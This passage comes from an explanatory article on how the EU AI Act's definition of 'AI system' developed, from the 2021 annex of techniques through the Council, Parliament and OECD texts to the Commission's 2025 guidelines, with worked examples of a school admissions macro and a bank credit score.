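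Poland also questioned "human-defined objectives" and proposed adding goals "defined by a self-contained algorithm", but gave no example. A program that learns to play chess may find intermediate goals by itself, such as controlling the centre of the board, but a person has still told it to win. Most such systems would therefore meet the original condition. The addition would matter for a system whose goals nobody could trace to a person.

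Others worried that the list would become outdated. Spain thought it was already incomplete and proposed a fourth entry for techniques that let systems interact, including game theory, negotiation and argumentation. Renda and Engler expected a broad definition to stay current longer than a narrow one, because the Commission could update the annex by delegated act instead of waiting years for a new law. Article 4 limited that power, since the Commission could only add techniques similar to those already listed. But most new methods would probably fit under machine learning or "statistical approaches" anyway, the same entries that critics said made the definition too broad.

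### What a broad definition takes from national law

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that, apart from any compliance burden, a broad definition could limit member states' power to regulate more systems. The AI Act harmonises national laws so that products can move freely across the EU. Where an EU law harmonises a field completely, member states may no longer add stricter rules and must set aside national rules that conflict with it, which lawyers call pre-emption.

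How much national law the proposal would pre-empt depends on the field it harmonises. Article 1 lays down harmonised rules for the sale and use of "AI systems", not only high-risk ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that this field includes every system that meets the definition. EU product laws do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements. The proposal would do so for most AI systems, so member states would have little room to regulate them even though few duties would apply under EU law.

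The two authors thought the proposal clearly restricted national rules on the sale of AI systems. A member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would have to rely on narrow exceptions and the Commission's approval. They found the proposal's effect on national rules about use uncertain. In a case brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice left room for national rules because the directive in question harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging and expressly let states go further in some areas. The proposal had no comparable wording for AI systems in general. France might therefore have had to set aside its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms where they covered systems that were not high-risk.

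This weakens the claim that the definition does no harm where the Act imposes no duties. It is also awkward for the campaigners, because a definition that covers every simple welfare program could prevent a national parliament from regulating those that Annex III omits. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Act might remove more regulation than it adds.

The breadth of the definition determines how much software this problem affects, but does not cause it. If the Act covered only machine learning, member states could again regulate rule-based systems as they liked, but a low-risk system that used machine learning would still be subject to few EU rules, and national law would offer little protection against it. A clause preserving national powers would address the problem directly. Poland proposed one in its comments to the Council of the EU. Member states would keep the right to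 restrict the use of specific types of AI systems in matters the Act did not cover.

### A broad definition with tailored duties

Renda and Engler wrote in February 2023, after the Council had adopted a narrower text. They proposed keeping the definition broad, possibly in line with the OECD's, and narrowing the duties instead. An EU AI Office would work with each sector's regulators to decide which "specific techniques and applications" were high-risk in that sector. The office would draw on experts in AI and in fields such as health and border control, consult stakeholders, and learn from providers' conformity assessments. It would also work with the sector regulators to adapt the requirements, because the AI Act proposal imposed the same full set on every high-risk system.

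This would deal with the macro better than a narrower definition would. Education regulators could exempt a program that checks addresses against a published catchment area and keep the duties for one that ranks children by their expected grades. The bank's credit formula would stay under the Act even though it is simple.

The drawback is that regulators would decide much of the law's meaning after it was adopted. Denmark already doubted that the Commission could lawfully change a list of techniques by delegated act, and deciding which systems bear the main duties is at least as important. Technique would also become a criterion again, so a developer might again choose a method because of how the law treats it. Renda and Engler acknowledge that the AI Office would need more resources than the board the Commission had proposed, and that keeping the member states in agreement would require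 care.

Companies might not welcome the flexibility either. Bryson and Haataja also wanted duties that rose gradually with risk. But Bryson reports in the von Ungern-Sternberg volume that software companies seem to prefer fixed levels because they want to know their obligations in advance. Under Renda and Engler's plan, the school could not be sure how the rules applied to its macro until the regulators had dealt with admissions software.

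## How the list gave way to the OECD definition

The governments that wanted a narrower definition got one in stages. In November 2021 the Council's negotiators added a condition to Article 3(1), and in December 2022 the Council deleted the 2021 Annex I. Parliament chose wording close to the OECD's and named no techniques. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a month before the EU institutions agreed on the Act. Article 3(1) of the adopted Act, Regulation 2024/1689, closely follows that revision.

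| Element | Slovenian text, November 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | Article 3(1), 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | System | System | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Techniques | All three entries of 2021 Annex I | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both | None | None | None in the article; two families in recital 12 |
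| Autonomy | In a recital only | "Elements of autonomy" | Varying levels | Varying levels, in a separate sentence | Varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after release | No mention | No mention | No mention | Varies between systems | Possible, not required |
| Objectives | Human-defined | A given set | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | How to achieve the objectives, by learning, reasoning or modelling | How to achieve the objectives | No mention | How to generate outputs from the input | How to generate outputs from the input |
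| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same four, as examples | Predictions, recommendations or decisions, as examples | All four, as examples | All four, as examples |

### Slovenia adds a condition

The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months, and the state that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021. Telecoms ministers met on 15 October and supported the law's general approach, but wanted more work on its scope and definitions. The presidency recorded this in its progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

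The compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), came a week later. It replaced "software" with "system", which addressed the complaint that the Commission's wording left out pure hardware. It also required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling". Slovenia intended this condition to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI.

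The presidency had also announced a refined list of techniques in its progress report, but the annex to the compromise text lists the same methods under the same three entries. Only the new condition could therefore narrow the definition, and it was not very strict. "Modelling" describes a good deal of ordinary statistics, including the bank's credit formula and a trend line through monthly sales. The school's macro was more likely to fall outside the definition, since comparing a postcode with a column is hardly learning or modelling, although a cautious lawyer might still have worried that it counted as "reasoning".

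### The Council deletes the annex

The Czech presidency went further a year later, and ministers adopted its text as the general approach on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in Article 3(1) itself instead of listing techniques in an annex, and two new recitals explain these terms. These changes were meant to distinguish AI more clearly from classical software.

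The annex's heading for statistics, search and optimisation disappeared, but most of the methods under it moved into the recitals. Recital 6a counted "statistical techniques for learning and inference" as machine learning methods, and named logistic regression and Bayesian estimation as examples. Search and optimisation appeared under both machine learning and logic. The definition still became narrower, because statistical methods now counted only when used to build a system that learns from data. A statistics office that adds up survey answers would no longer have had to ask whether it was using "statistical approaches" covered by the definition. Another recital excluded systems that use only rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically.

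The Commission also lost its power to amend the list by delegated act. It could instead adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law and are voted on by committees of member-state representatives. These acts could specify the technical elements of the two families but not add a third. The families were now in Article 3(1), so only the legislators could change them. This largely answered Denmark's doubt about delegating an essential part of the law.

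Slovenia (2022) objected to an earlier Czech draft in a discussion paper of 10 October 2022. It argued that learning, modelling and reasoning distinguish AI, and that techniques are only ways of carrying them out. It wanted Article 3(1) to use the OECD's concepts so that the Act would be compatible with other countries' rules and have greater international reach. It said governments that wanted to regulate fewer systems could exclude some in the article on scope without redefining AI. Slovenia also feared that the Czech wording would miss search methods such as genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by varying and selecting them.

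The general approach partly met that last concern by mentioning search and optimisation in the recitals. It did less to address another of Slovenia's objections, about old expert systems. People write all the rules of such a system, so the recital on human-defined rules seems to exclude it, but recital 6b lists expert systems as a logic- and knowledge-based approach. The final Act contains the same conflict.

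BusinessEurope, a federation of European employers, praised the Council's decisions on the definition but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the law.

### Parliament, the OECD and the final wording

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In a recital, it called for close alignment with international organisations to ensure legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance. Parliament's definition in Article 3(1) was the broadest of the EU versions because it required neither a technique nor inference. Even the payroll program could have qualified, because it runs on a machine, calculates without help once it has the hours, and determines what people receive. Parliament relied on the recital, which mentioned learning, reasoning and modelling, to separate AI from simpler software.

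Before the final agreement, three JRC researchers, including Fernandez Llorca and Gomez, and Gabriele Mazzini of the Commission compared the Commission, Council and Parliament versions. They argued that a definition that lists "content" as an output already covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. They also pointed out that some generative AI does not use a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks), so rules on foundation models would not cover all of it. Parliament had left "content" out of its list of outputs, which probably mattered little because the words "such as" kept the list open. The final Act restored "content" to the list.

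The OECD's November 2023 revision also added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition. It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", which covers goals that a system learns from its training data without anyone stating them. Most importantly, it made inference part of the definition, so that an AI system is now one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

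*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a March 2026 study that traced most regulatory definitions to a few sources, describes a feedback loop between the OECD and the EU. According to the study, the OECD explained in a 2024 memorandum that it had shaped the revision partly to support alignment with work under way in the EU. The EU's negotiators then moved towards the OECD's text. Slovenia had used the verb "infers" two years earlier, but it had based its wording on the OECD's 2019 account of how an AI system works, so it is hard to say who borrowed from whom.

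The OECD definition still appealed to the EU because it offered compatibility with trading partners' rules, and recital 12 of the final Act refers to international convergence. But the Act makes autonomy part of what an AI system is, while the OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in autonomy.

### Inference and recital 12

Article 3(1) of the final Act lists no techniques, so the definition relies on inference to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data. Recital 12 uses it more broadly, for both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The bank's computer derives a model when it calculates the weights from past loans, and obtains an output when it applies them to a new applicant.

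The recital then describes the techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, which learns from data how to achieve objectives, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which infer from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation". It thus keeps two of the three headings of the 2021 Annex I, without the long lists of methods under them. It omits the heading on statistics, search and optimisation, as well as the Council's explicit mention of logistic regression.

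The 2021 proposal would have covered a system only if it used a technique on the list. Article 3(1) of the final Act instead requires that a system infer, and the two families of techniques in recital 12 only help people interpret that requirement. A system built with a future technique can therefore qualify if it infers, without an amendment to the law. The legislators also dropped the Commission's power to update the list of techniques and required it to issue guidelines on the definition.

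The change made the test less precise. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue that "infer how to generate outputs" is still vague and ambiguous when applied to real examples. The payroll program would pass the test if inference meant only producing an output from an input. Limiting inference to deriving a model from data would exclude expert systems, although recital 12 is clearly meant to include systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

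*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* attributes part of the problem with the definition to its origin. The OECD wrote it for a non-binding recommendation and deliberately left liability aside. An open definition suits that purpose better than it suits a law that has to assign duties. The paper focuses mainly on the distinction between an AI system and an AI model, because the Act puts separate obligations on providers of general-purpose models. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. For neural networks, it proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, while the system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

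### The Commission's guidelines

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The Commission released its guidelines four days later, according to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence AI System Definition* (2025). The 29 July version of the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment.

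Most of these elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers. A system lacks autonomy only if people control it entirely by hand, so one that produces its own output from data a person typed in has enough. Adaptiveness, the ability to change its behaviour while in use, is optional. The elements also need not all be present throughout a system's life, so the bank's model can qualify even though it stopped learning before the bank began using it.

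The remaining element is inference, which the Commission explains mainly through the two families of techniques in recital 12. Its list of logic- and knowledge-based methods closely follows the Council's recital 6b of 2022. The Commission then describes four groups of systems that fall, or may fall, outside the definition.

| Group | The Commission's examples | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or allocates satellite bandwidth | They improve established methods and do not go beyond basic data processing |
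| Basic data processing | A database filter, a standard spreadsheet, a sales dashboard | They follow fixed instructions or only present data |
| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good answer quickly) | A chess program that searches moves and scores positions by preset rules | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow | A basic statistical learning rule can match their performance |

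The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Other attempts to make the definition usable start from the same seven elements. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, builds a framework for working through them.

### Objections to the exclusions

Recital 12 describes the ability to infer as the key characteristic of AI systems. The European Commission accepts that some systems can infer but excludes them because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The recital partly supports this exclusion, since it contrasts inference with "basic data processing". But requiring systems to adjust their output is hard to reconcile with the rule that adaptiveness is optional.

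According to the Commission, many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Age is a poor guide to this, because expert systems for medical diagnosis date from the 1970s and the Commission's guidelines give early ones as examples of AI. A transitional rule in the Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their makers change them significantly. The criterion would therefore matter most for new systems built with old methods, which can affect people as much as any other system.

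Techniques again help determine whether a system counts as AI. The Commission calls the two families "AI techniques" and uses the term in its heading for the inference element, although it does not appear in Article 3(1). The Commission's exclusions also depend partly on method, and not always consistently. It counts search methods as AI techniques but excludes the chess program, which searches through possible moves. Under the guidelines, though, unlike under the 2021 list, the result also depends on what a method does in the system. Machine learning that only speeds up a physics simulation can fall outside the definition, while the same technique in a recruitment tool would fall within it.

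### The macro and the credit score again

The school's macro is now much less likely to count as an AI system. People wrote its only rule, and it runs in a standard spreadsheet. It also closely resembles the Commission's example of a database query that finds all customers who bought a certain product.

It is less certain whether the school's program would count as AI if it also gave priority to siblings and to children with medical needs, and combined these rules with distance to rank the applicants. People would still have written every rule, which points to exclusion, but the same is true of the early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. The guidelines give no clear test for when hand-written rules become encoded knowledge from which a system infers. Whether a program counts as AI also does not depend on the harm it does. A program like the one at St George's would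 probably count if a computer had learned its rules from past admissions, but probably not if its author had written them all by hand.

Even if the original macro were an AI system, the school might avoid the main duties. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, including many that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Council of the EU had proposed a similar exemption in 2022 for systems whose outputs are "purely accessory" to a decision. The exemption would be much less likely to cover the program that ranks children.

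The bank's credit score is the harder case. The Council's 2022 text plainly covered it, since recital 6a named logistic regression. Article 3(1) and recital 12 of the final Act suggest that the Act covers it too, because a computer derived the weights from past loans, so the rules were not defined by people alone. The same reasoning applies if a programmer later types the weights into ordinary code, because the definition also depends on how developers built the system. The final Act, like the proposal, lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use.

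The Commission's guidelines put this result in doubt. They exclude systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up and approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". On one reading, any model based on logistic regression is outside the Act. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only tools that make such methods faster, so it would not cover the bank's software, which estimates whether a person will repay. The weather and satellite examples support the narrower reading. The remark about many years of use supports the wider reading, because lenders have relied on logistic regression for decades.

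It is also unclear whether the exclusion for simple prediction covers the bank's formula. The Commission's examples mostly predict an average, which would give every applicant the same risk of default. The bank's formula does more, because it estimates risk from each applicant's details. But the guidelines do not define a "basic statistical learning rule", and logistic regression might count as one, since it is among the first methods statistics students learn.

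If the wider reading is right, a lender that uses a neural network must meet the high-risk obligations while a competitor that uses regression does not, even if both reject the same applicants. Commission staff warned against this kind of distortion in 2021. A bank that relied on the wider reading would also take a legal risk, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of Article 3(1).
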